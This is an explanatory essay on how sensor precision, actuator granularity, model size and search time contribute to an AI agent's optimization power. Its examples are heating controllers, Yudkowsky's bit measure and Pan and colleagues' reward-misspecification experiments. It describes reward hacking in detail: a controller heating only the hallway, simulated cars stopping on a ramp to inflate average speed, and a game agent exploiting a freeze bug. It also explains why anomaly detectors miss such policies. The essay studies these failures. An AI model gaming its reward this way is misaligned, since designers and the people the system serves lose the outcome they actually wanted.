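# Sensor precision, actuator granularity and the components of an agent's optimization power

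## Optimization power and the four things that shape it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Optimization power is how strongly an agent can steer outcomes toward whatever it is optimizing. A chess program that beats every human player has a lot of it within chess, and a thermostat has a little within one room. Optimization power matters in AI safety because designers rarely write down exactly what they want. A weak agent may never find the flaw in a badly written objective, while a stronger one may find and exploit it.

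Four properties of an agent affect its strength: how precisely it senses, how finely it can act, how large a model computes its decisions, and how much search goes into finding good decisions. A developer can buy a better camera without buying a bigger computer, so it matters in practice whether these properties all contribute to one number or are separate quantities.

### The loop, in one heated house

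*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of an AI agent. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, requires only sensors that perceive an environment and effectors that act on it, so a thermostat qualifies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat to introduce reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. The agent reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It switches at random at first, but over many attempts it settles on a rule that earns more points. This rule, which maps what the agent observes to what it does, is called its policy.

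In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) equipped an occupied house in Madrid with a heating controller much more elaborate than a thermostat. A heat pump warms water that runs through pipes under the floors. Every 30 minutes, the controller receives the temperature and humidity of each zone of the house, the weather, the time and the heat pump's electricity use. A neural network uses these readings to set the water temperature and the position of each valve. The house responds slowly to the heating, and it is also affected by sun through the living room's glass front or somebody showering with the bathroom door open.

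That is the whole loop of observation, policy, action and outcome. The network receives only the readings, not the full state of the house, and it can change the room temperature only through the water and the valves, so both the readings and the controls limit what it can achieve.

### The four axes

Sensor precision, which some papers call observation fidelity, is how finely and reliably an agent's observations distinguish states of the world. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a problem caused by a coarse sensor in a field test of home heating and cooling. The learned controller used a high-resolution reading of the air returning to the system, but it could act only by changing the setpoint of an ordinary thermostat. The thermostat's own sensor rounded its readings, and the thermostat often stopped the system early. As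 a result, energy use was lower than the controller predicted, and the data for its further learning were biased.

Sensors can lose precision through lag as well as rounding. A slow sensor's reading reflects the room as it was some minutes ago. Engineers describe this lag by a time constant, the time a sensor takes to complete 63.2% of its full response to a sudden change (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*). A missing sensor is the extreme case, because the agent can't distinguish between states that differ only in the missing quantity. Manjavacas and colleagues found that two readings from their simulation, one of them diffuse sunlight, were not available in the real house, and they had to retrain the controller without them.

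Actuator granularity, or action resolution, is the size of the steps between the actions an agent can choose. The Madrid controller can set the water temperature to any value from 25 to 45 °C. Its network also outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each valve, but in practice the valves are either open or shut. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied granularity by rounding every action to the nearest multiple of a number ε. For the Madrid water temperature, an ε of 5 °C would leave five settings and an ε of 1 °C would leave 21.

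Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that computes the policy. It limits how complicated a policy the agent can hold. A tiny network might learn to make the water warmer when it is colder outside. But it may be unable to represent a policy that cuts the water temperature on a clear March morning before the sun reaches the living-room glass, because that requires combining the hour, the month, the radiation reading and the state of the room. A larger network can hold a more complicated policy, but training may not produce one, and Pan and colleagues warn that larger models are not always more capable.

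Search time is the computation used to find a good policy or a good action, and it can come before installation or at run time. In Madrid nearly all of it came before installation. The network trained on 200 simulated heating seasons, and once in the house it only had to compute an answer from the current readings. Model predictive control, the main alternative among advanced methods for buildings, does its search at run time. At every step it uses a model of the building to work out the best sequence of settings for the coming hours or days. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* describes the same two arrangements in general terms. Search can produce a controller, as training does, or it can run inside one, as in a chess program that examines many moves before it plays one. A result about adding search in training may not apply to adding search at run time, or vice versa.

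### Control rate and action reach

Two other properties of an agent's actions are easy to mistake for granularity, and much of the evidence people cite about fine control is about one of them.

Control rate is how often the agent can choose a new action. The Madrid controller chooses twice an hour. During development, the team tried up to twelve choices an hour and saw no substantial improvement, because a heated floor responds far more slowly than that. Frequent restarts would also have worn the heat pump's compressor. The water temperature stayed continuous throughout, so only the rate changed, not the step size. The rate can also be varied on its own in robot control, where decisions are much more frequent. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares controllers that decide 31.25 times a second with versions that decide about 7.8 times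 a second, and most of them did worse at the lower rate.

In a moving machine, the rate of action and the fineness of action are hard to separate. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the frequency of a recorded sequence of robot actions fixes both the time and the distance between consecutive targets. An arm that travels at 30 centimetres a second passes targets 2 centimetres apart at 15 actions a second, and half a centimetre apart at 60. The motion becomes finer even though the smallest step the arm can take stays the same. Pan and colleagues also mix the two ideas. They illustrate precise action with a self-driving car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second, which is a change of rate, but their experiment varied the rounding of acceleration.

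Action reach is which kinds of action an agent can take. Manjavacas and colleagues tested three versions of their controller in simulation: one set only the water temperature, one set only the valves while the water stayed at 35 °C, and one set both. However well it learned, the valves-only version could not save energy by running cooler water, because it could not change the water temperature.

For agents built on language models, reach depends mostly on tools, the functions a model can call to read a file, send an email or move money. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 such tools and separated those for perceiving and reasoning from those that directly change something outside the model. The second group grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This growth is not a gain in granularity, because an agent that acquires a payment tool can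 do a new kind of thing rather than an old thing in smaller steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise treats affordances, the scope of actions open to an agent, as a pillar of agency distinct from its intelligence.

Published terms do not follow these distinctions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines control granularity as how precisely an agent can influence a vehicle's motion, and contrasts discrete decisions about behaviour with continuous commands for steering and acceleration. Switching to continuous commands makes the steps smaller, but it also extends the agent's reach by giving it direct control of the steering. "Action space" is used even more loosely. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which draws on more than 13,000 trials with real robots, uses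 the phrase to cover whether commands are absolute or relative, how many the policy predicts at once, and whether they refer to the robot's joints or to the space it works in, none of which is a step size.

### Measuring results and measuring options

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimization power in two essays of 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power* and *Optimization*. It requires an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, by the agent's own preferences, and some way to count outcomes. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

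power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the agent achieves the second best. Two outcomes, the best and the second best, are at least that good, so the fraction is 2/8, or 1/4, and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits and the worst would give 0. Each additional bit halves the fraction, so 20 bits corresponds to a fraction of about one in a million.

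Outcomes are seldom equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews several such proposals, replaces the plain count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent had not acted. This makes the measure usable on a house, but the result depends heavily on the default. Suppose the controller keeps every room comfortable for a day. If an unheated house would manage that on one day in sixteen, the controller has exerted 4 bits. If the default is instead an ordinary thermostat that manages it every other day, the controller has exerted only 1 bit. According to Demski's essay, the difficulty is that a controller takes only one path through the world, so the space of alternatives depends on somebody's judgement about what would otherwise have happened.

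The measure has other limits. It uses only the order of outcomes, so a second-best outcome scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or far worse. It also counts whatever the environment makes easy as part of the agent's optimization power. One reader of the 2023 post imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet the scores differ enormously. Yudkowsky expected that exact figures would be unobtainable for most real problems and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate.

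Pan and colleagues define optimization power differently, as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". Model size, training steps, action space and observation space together determine that search space. For example, if a heating controller's sensor distinguishes 10 room temperatures and its heater has 5 settings, a policy assigns one setting to each reading, so there are 5¹⁰ possible policies, a little under 10 million. Doubling the settings raises the count to 10 billion, while doubling the readings instead raises it to about 95 trillion. Most of these policies are useless or nearly identical to one another, which is why the word "effective" matters so much in the definition. A small network cannot represent most of the policies, and a short training run will not find the good ones among the rest. Pan and colleagues give no formula for how many of the policies to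 count.

Yudkowsky's measure is about results and Pan and colleagues' definition is about options, so an agent can score high on one and low on the other. The agent with two buttons has very few policies, but the right button may be worth 20 bits or more on Yudkowsky's measure. An agent with trillions of policies that settles on a bad one scores close to zero on the same measure. The two definitions also treat an agent's resources differently. Yudkowsky recalls a suggestion that an AI's intelligence be scored by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He objects that the system spends these resources, so they belong in the denominator, because he defines intelligence as efficient optimization. Pan and colleagues count much the same resources as sources of power.

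### When the score and the goal differ

Neither definition specifies what the agent is optimizing. The agent trains on a score called the proxy reward. Its designers use this proxy because the true reward, the score they care about, is hard to measure.

In a hypothetical house with four rooms, one of them a hallway, a heating controller's proxy reward is one point for each half hour in which the hallway is comfortable, minus the cost of electricity. The true reward, which the designers care about, is the average number of points over all four rooms, minus the same cost. One policy keeps every room comfortable for 44 of the day's 48 half hours at a cost of 20, so its proxy and true rewards are both 24. Another policy shuts the valves in the other three rooms and heats only the hallway, for all 48 half hours, at a cost of 6. This raises the proxy reward to 42 but lowers the true reward to 6,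 because three rooms are cold all day.

Heating only the hallway is an exploitable behaviour because it raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. An agent that adopts such a behaviour is reward hacking. The agent needs no malice and little intelligence to do this, but it does need a separate valve for each room. With one valve for the whole house, the same flawed score would have done no harm, because no available policy could exploit it.

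Choosing a proxy more carefully helps only to a limited extent. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including partly random ones, two genuinely different reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is too strict to be useful, and that a definition of reward hacking should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with and should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The hallway would probably count as a reasonable proxy, since in most houses a warm hallway goes with warm rooms, and the honest policy's score of 24 could serve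 as the threshold. Still, the theorem implies that the choice of agent matters as much as the choice of score. If nearly every proxy can be exploited by some policy, the risk of hacking depends heavily on which policies a particular agent can reach, which the four axes help determine.

There are three views of how sensors, actuators, model size and search time relate to optimization power. On the single-quantity view, power is one number, and these four axes matter only through their contribution to it. On the separate-axes view, which Pan and colleagues' experiments illustrate by varying one capability at a time, power splits into components that can grow independently and may affect the true reward differently. On the interaction view, which draws on theorems about sensing and control, how much each axis matters depends on the others, so a more precise sensor may help one agent a lot and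 another not at all.

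## The view that optimization power is one quantity

The single-quantity view starts from the observation that a house kept comfortable through a cold day is equally pleasant whether its controller has a precise thermometer and a crude valve or the reverse. On this view, optimization power is power over outcomes, so two agents that hit equally small targets are equally powerful, whatever their equipment. Yudkowsky's measure in bits fits this view because it is calculated without any information about how an agent works.

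The view also fits how engineers trade one resource for another. If a thermometer has a random error of about 1 °C, a controller that averages 100 independent readings can cut the error to about 0.1 °C, so a little memory and arithmetic make up for a poor sensor. A heater that can only be on or off gives roughly half power if it runs every other minute, because a heavy floor evens out the difference. All such improvements can be measured in bits, which can be added together. An agent that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) in one room and a one-in-eight target (3 bits) in an unconnected room has hit a one-in-32 target (5 bits) overall.

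### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious single number comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action. Each μ is an environment, which determines the rewards and therefore the goal. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives a weight of about one in a million. The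 sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is bounded.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action earned reward after which observation would score higher, because it earns some reward in a great many simple environments.

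Different improvements raise the same total. Legg and Hutter describe a game that rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down". The table learner can't exploit this game because its table doesn't record its previous action, but a version with a longer memory can. In another game, the agent gets a small reward every turn for resting at the bottom of a slide, while climbing brings no reward at first and a much larger one on the next turn. An agent has to look two turns ahead to see that climbing is better. More memory and more search at run time both increase Υ, and it's impossible to tell from Υ alone which of them caused an increase.

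Legg and Hutter defend measuring intelligence without regard to how an agent gets its results. Some definitions also require the agent to use limited resources well, a requirement they call "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if limits on computing are a fact of nature, because every real agent already faces them. And if somebody found a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would score as high as a clever algorithm with the same behaviour. Such a table would be an extreme case of a large model with almost no search at run time.

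Υ and Yudkowsky's bits are still different quantities. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a brilliant AI with sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything outside itself. That AI would have no optimization power, but the same program could have a very high Υ, because Legg and Hutter's agent always has a channel for its actions. Another comment imagined giving the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, which would make him far more powerful than Einstein without making him any cleverer. Anyone who holds the single-quantity view has to choose whether that quantity measures what an agent can achieve in its actual position or what its program would achieve on average across many positions.

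### Whether a camera is part of the agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent receives symbols from a fixed set of perceptions and sends symbols from a fixed set of actions. The agent is only the rule that connects the two sets. One of their examples has three observations: cold, warm and hot. A sensor rounds the temperature to one of these words before the symbol reaches the agent, so the rounding belongs to the environment. Legg and Hutter present this generality about sensors and actuators as a strength of the definition. But it also means that a better thermometer can't raise an agent's Υ, because it changes the environment and leaves the agent the same.

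This is the usual boundary in reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware should usually count as part of the environment. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) also draws the boundary between the agent's internal "brain" and an external world that includes its body. With this boundary, model size and search time are properties of the agent, while sensor precision and actuator granularity are properties of its task. A developer who fits a better camera has made the task easier. Optimization power can still be treated as one quantity, but a score obtained with one set of sensors and actuators may not hold for another.

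Russell and Norvig's definition instead suggests that the sensors belong to the agent, since their agent perceives through sensors and acts through effectors. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes it alongside a 1996 definition by Franklin and Graesser, who describe the agent as part of the environment it senses. If the sensors belong to the agent, a better camera makes the agent more powerful, and the same network installed in two differently equipped houses is two agents of different power. Pan and colleagues' definition fits this view better, because they list the observation and action spaces among the sources of optimization power.

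There may be no fact that settles the matter. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any judgement about a system's agency depends on prior choices, one of which is where the agent ends. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of an agent in a neural network could likewise enclose every layer or only the last few. Moving it inward would make the early layers part of the sensor, so the same machine would count as having a smaller model and a better sensor.

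*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This objection is serious for agency but weaker against a measure of power. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people can still compare the speeds of cars because they measure them all relative to the road.

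The measure needs the same boundary between agent and environment in every comparison, because the boundary can change the score. The heating controller described earlier exerted 4 bits compared with an unheated house, but only 1 bit compared with a house run by an ordinary thermostat. The unheated house is the right comparison if the heat pump is part of the agent, since removing the agent also removes the heating. If the heat pump is part of the environment, it remains, and the natural comparison is with whatever else would run it, such as the thermostat.

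### Rare outcomes and good outcomes

Bits depend only on the order of outcomes, so they don't measure how good a solution is. In a 2012 post, *How to measure optimisation power*, Stuart Armstrong gave the extreme case of an AI that finds a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better. He argued that nobody need fear such an AI.

Several replies defended the measure. If half of all possible solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, a single bit is enough to reach one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. On this defence, the problem has little room for improvement, and the agent is no weaker for that. The defence is reasonable if the question is how strong the agent is, but it doesn't address Armstrong's concern, which was how much difference the agent will make.

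An agent can also have large effects while exerting little optimization power. One comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. Without the AI, the coin would avoid heads half the time, so the AI can exert only about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and encloses the sun in solar collectors to power its checks that the coin is gone. The measure covers only the outcomes the agent has preferences about, so it leaves out side effects, however large.

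Bits can also fail to track the difficulty of a task. Another reply to Armstrong compared subtraction with the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Subtraction is trivial, while no known method solves the logical problem quickly in every case. Yet the two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at each, and a pocket calculator then scores as many bits as a machine that could solve any such formula. When a commenter raised a similar case under his own essay, Yudkowsky replied that a task looks easy to people who can see the short program that solves it. For a searcher that can only guess and check, the rarer target is harder. This is a fair reply, but it concedes that bits measure difficulty for a searcher of that kind, and real agents can usually do more than guess and check.

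### The choice of outcomes and baseline

The score also depends on how one divides up the possible outcomes, so actuator granularity is a problem for the single-quantity view. Suppose 35 °C is the best water temperature for a house, and each temperature a controller can set counts as one outcome. A controller with five settings, 5 °C apart, picks 35 °C and hits a one-in-five target, worth 2.3 bits. A controller with 21 settings, 1 °C apart, picks 35 °C and hits a one-in-21 target, worth 4.4 bits. The water is equally warm in both houses, but the second controller scores 2.1 bits more because it has more settings that it did not use.

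Fixing the outcomes and their default probabilities before looking at the agent avoids this. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, participants considered where those probabilities could come from, using the example of a robot that tidies a room. One objected that the chance of a tidy room without the robot exists only in somebody's beliefs, so the robot's power would depend partly on what the observer knows. Another answered that an experiment could supply the probability, by setting up the same messy room twice, putting the robot in one, and recording what happens in both. That works for a room but is much harder for an agent that acts once, on something nobody can set up again.

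### How two agents can swap rank

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares two ways to make the score reflect how good an outcome is. Both use a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. One replaces the share of default probability with a share of default utility. This is the fraction of the utility expected without the agent, measured upward from the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Its weakness is that it depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome has zero probability. If a bad enough outcome is added, the differences among the others hardly affect the score, which moves back toward Yudkowsky's plain bits.

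The other proposal draws on John Wentworth's proof that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length, in bits, of a certain coded description. However, the difference in bits between two actions is just the difference in their expected utility. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every number in the utility function doubles the difference in bits without changing the agent's behaviour.

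A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a house without a controller is equally likely to have 24, 22, 21, 20, 13, 8, 4 or 0 comfortable hours in a day. Controller A provides 20 comfortable hours every day, while controller B provides 24 on half the days and none on the rest.

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged over days | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
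| Utility-weighted bits, averaged over days | 0.36 | 1.11 | B |
| Average comfortable hours | 20 | 12 | A |
| Standard deviations above the default average | +0.70 | −0.23 | A |

B averages 1.5 bits a day, with 3 on good days and none on bad ones, while A earns 1 bit every day. B is also ahead when bits are weighted by utility. A is ahead on average hours and on the measure in the last row, which a commenter on the 2023 post suggested. Wentworth's version follows average hours, so it puts A ahead by 8 bits if the unit of utility is an hour and by 480 if it is a minute.

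Yudkowsky's bits look especially odd here because B leaves the house less comfortable on average than having no controller, which would give 14 comfortable hours. A house left to chance would average about 1.09 bits, slightly more than A. For agents whose results vary, Yudkowsky's essay also suggests ranking whole plans by expected utility and measuring how rare it is for a plan to be as good as the agent's. That would put A ahead, but it requires a list of all possible plans and a weight for each.

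Weights are also needed when an agent might have many different goals. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner bases a measure of power on how well an agent could do on average over randomly drawn goals. If the value of each outcome is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one outcome averages 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two averages 2/3. These averages depend on how the goals are drawn.

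*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which concerns people who take advice from an AI, defines a person's power as a family of numbers, one for each possible goal. One person has more power than another only if every number is at least as high, so many pairs can't be ranked. Combining the numbers into one requires choosing a weight for each goal, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose one heating system can guarantee 0.9 on warmth and 0.2 on dry air, and another can guarantee 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If warmth counts for three-quarters of the total, the first leads by 0.73 to 0.55.

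Universal intelligence has the same problem, because its weights come from the length of programs, and that length depends on the computer that runs them. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference computers. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference computer is restricted. The weights also use Kolmogorov complexity (K), which no program can compute exactly, so any real test can only approximate universal intelligence.

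### A low score without a diagnosis

A single number is still useful once people have agreed on the goal, the outcomes and the baseline. They can use it to tell whether an upgrade made a controller stronger at its task, or which of two controllers is stronger, without examining the controllers' internals.

A single score for optimization power doesn't show why a controller is weak. Suppose four heating controllers each score 1 bit. The first has a thermometer that distinguishes only cold from warm, the second has a valve with only two positions, the third has a network too small to account for the afternoon sun, and the fourth was trained for only an hour. Each needs a different fix, and a larger network would do little for the controller with the bad thermometer.

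A single score is compatible with separate components. Legg and Hutter describe a popular view in psychology that puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialized abilities branching below it. The evidence for general intelligence is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Machines need not follow that pattern, because an engineer can replace a machine's camera without changing its network.

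## The view that power divides into separate axes

The separate-axes view grew out of experiments that Pan and colleagues ran in 2022 to find out whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more than weaker agents do. They changed one part of an agent at a time, held the rest fixed, and observed the effect on the true reward.

### Four simulated tasks and nine flawed scores

In the traffic task, the agent drives a few self-driving cars among many simulated cars that imitate human drivers. It observes the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets the acceleration of each car it drives. One road layout has a ramp that joins a highway, and another has a bottleneck.

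In the COVID task, the agent governs a simulated town. Each day it sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and it raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The simulator comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). In the glucose task, the agent reads a diabetic patient's noisy glucose monitor every five minutes and chooses an insulin dose. The last task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and sees only the pixels on the screen.

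Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards of three types for these tasks. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration. A proxy with an ontological error uses the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, such as average speed instead of commute time to measure congestion. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

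They then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy:

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell as networks grew | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: small penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic: small penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic: average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic: speed near the merge only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
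| COVID: small penalty for illness | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID: no political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid: small penalty for jerky movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid: extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose: health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, meaning that the true reward fell. In four of those five, the fall was a phase transition, a sudden qualitative change in the agent's behaviour. Three of the four ontological errors led to misalignment, as did one of the four cases of misweighting, but nine cases are too few to rank the types of error.

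### Model size and the merging cars

Model size was the main axis. Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In the misaligned cases, larger networks generally received more proxy reward and less true reward.

Their clearest example is the highway ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. In a hypothetical case with round numbers, nine cars are on the highway and the agent controls a tenth on the ramp. If the agent's car merges, the others have to make room, and all ten travel at 26 metres a second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 30 metres a second, and the average is 27. Stopping therefore earns the higher proxy reward, even though it lengthens the commute of the car on the ramp.

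Stopping the agent's car raises the average speed but also lengthens the average commute. Over a 3-kilometre stretch, merging gives every driver a commute of about 115 seconds. If the agent's car stops, the other nine drivers need only 100 seconds each, but the agent's car is still on the ramp when the simulation ends. If that happens after 1,000 seconds, the average commute is at least 190 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed only because the highway cars outnumber the stopped one, and at these speeds there must be at least seven of them.

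Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop on the ramp. The change was abrupt, so someone who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

The reason size should matter here is less obvious. "Brake if you are on the ramp" is a very simple driving policy, and a small network could probably represent it. The larger networks may therefore do better because training finds better policies for them, rather than because they can represent more complex ones. The experiment leaves this possibility open because Pan and colleagues enlarged the actor, the network that chooses the actions, together with the critic, the network that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. A better critic improves the search for a policy but plays no part in driving the car afterwards, so some of the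 effect of "model size" may be an effect of better search.

In the COVID task, the proxy reward covered public health and the economy but not political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low, which scored well on the proxy. The true reward fell because it also included the political cost of imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them.

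The glucose result was less dramatic. The proxy reward measured the patient's medical risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient who pays for it. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. Overall, the larger networks' treatment was more expensive.

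The game Riverraid shows that a flawed proxy can be harmless. One proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the ordinary game score, which comes largely from shooting things. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

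### Training steps, action resolution and testing rate

A larger network does not always make a more capable agent, so an effect of network size might not be an effect of capability. Pan and colleagues added the other axes to check for this. The abstract of their 2021 workshop paper lists model size, action resolution and observation noise, and the 2022 version adds training time.

One experiment varied the number of training steps in Riverraid, using a proxy reward that penalized jerky movement too little. At first the proxy and true rewards rose together, but with further training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. A misweighted Riverraid proxy of this type is among the four that did no harm as networks grew, so longer training exposed a flaw that larger networks had not.

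They kept the network size fixed in the traffic task and varied the action resolution by changing ε, the rounding step for each acceleration. As ε shrank and the actions became finer, the true reward fell, but the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

To increase observation fidelity, they raised the rate of random testing in the COVID task, which gave the agent more accurate information about the epidemic. The proxy reward again showed no clear change, and the true reward fell slightly.

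### Correlated rewards and unreliable alarms

To check whether the proxies were simply bad, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across repeated runs of the same policy, for policies early in training and for fully trained ones. The correlation was positive in most cases. It was lower after training but still high, and hacking occurred anyway. The exception was the highway ramp with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative.

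Even average speed looks like a sensible proxy under ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* found that when self-driving cars imitated human drivers, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a designer looking at data on human driving would have no reason to distrust the proxy.

A designer who sees no warning in the trend across smaller networks or in the correlation might still notice that a policy behaves strangely. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly for detecting such policies. A detector receives a trusted policy, from a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing their true rewards.

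Their baseline detectors measure how differently two policies act in the same situation. One measure, the Hellinger distance, runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. Suppose that at some point on the ramp, the trusted policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy does the reverse. The distance is √(1 − (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9))), or about 0.63. A detector combines these distances over a whole run and raises an alarm if the result is large.

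None of the detectors was reliable. Each scored below 60% on at least one of the benchmark's tasks, where guessing would score 50%. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one.

*Correlated Proxies* gives a reason to doubt any alarm that compares only actions. In its version of the glucose task, one policy gave slightly less insulin at each step than a safe policy, and these small differences accumulated until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states the patient passes through would catch this, even if comparing individual doses did not.

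### Four gauges or four components

Pan and colleagues' reasoning is closer to the single-quantity view than their reputation suggests. They treated training steps, action resolution and observation fidelity, along with model size, as measures of the same underlying power. On that reasoning, all four should give similar results.

The true reward tended to fall as agents became more capable, whichever kind of capability was increased. The effect on the proxy reward varied. Larger networks and longer training raised it, while finer actions and more testing left it roughly where it was. Differences between tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues varied both network size and action resolution in traffic, and both network size and testing rate in COVID. This is the study's best evidence for separate axes, although the extra experiments were run for another purpose.

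The evidence doesn't show which axis matters most. Training steps, action resolution and observation fidelity were each studied on a single task, and the three tasks were different, so a larger fall in true reward along one axis could reflect the task or the proxy. The axes also lack a common unit. Ten times as many parameters, an ε half as large and twice as many tests all count as "more capability", but nobody has said how to convert one into another. The true reward lost per point of proxy reward gained doesn't work as a common unit, because finer actions and more testing raised proxy reward by about zero, so the ratio has no stable value.

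### Why the proxy reward stayed flat

If finer actions and better observations add optimization power, it is odd that they did not help the agent get more proxy reward, the one thing it was optimizing.

Whether a smaller ε gives an agent more power depends partly on how power is defined. Every multiple of 1.0 is also a multiple of 0.5, so an agent that goes from an ε of 1.0 to an ε of 0.5 keeps all its old policies and gains new ones. Its power has therefore grown by Pan and colleagues' definition, which counts the policies available to an agent. The highest proxy reward it can achieve either rises or stays the same. If the agent achieves the same proxy reward as before, it has gained no power by Yudkowsky's measure, applied to outcomes ranked by proxy reward.

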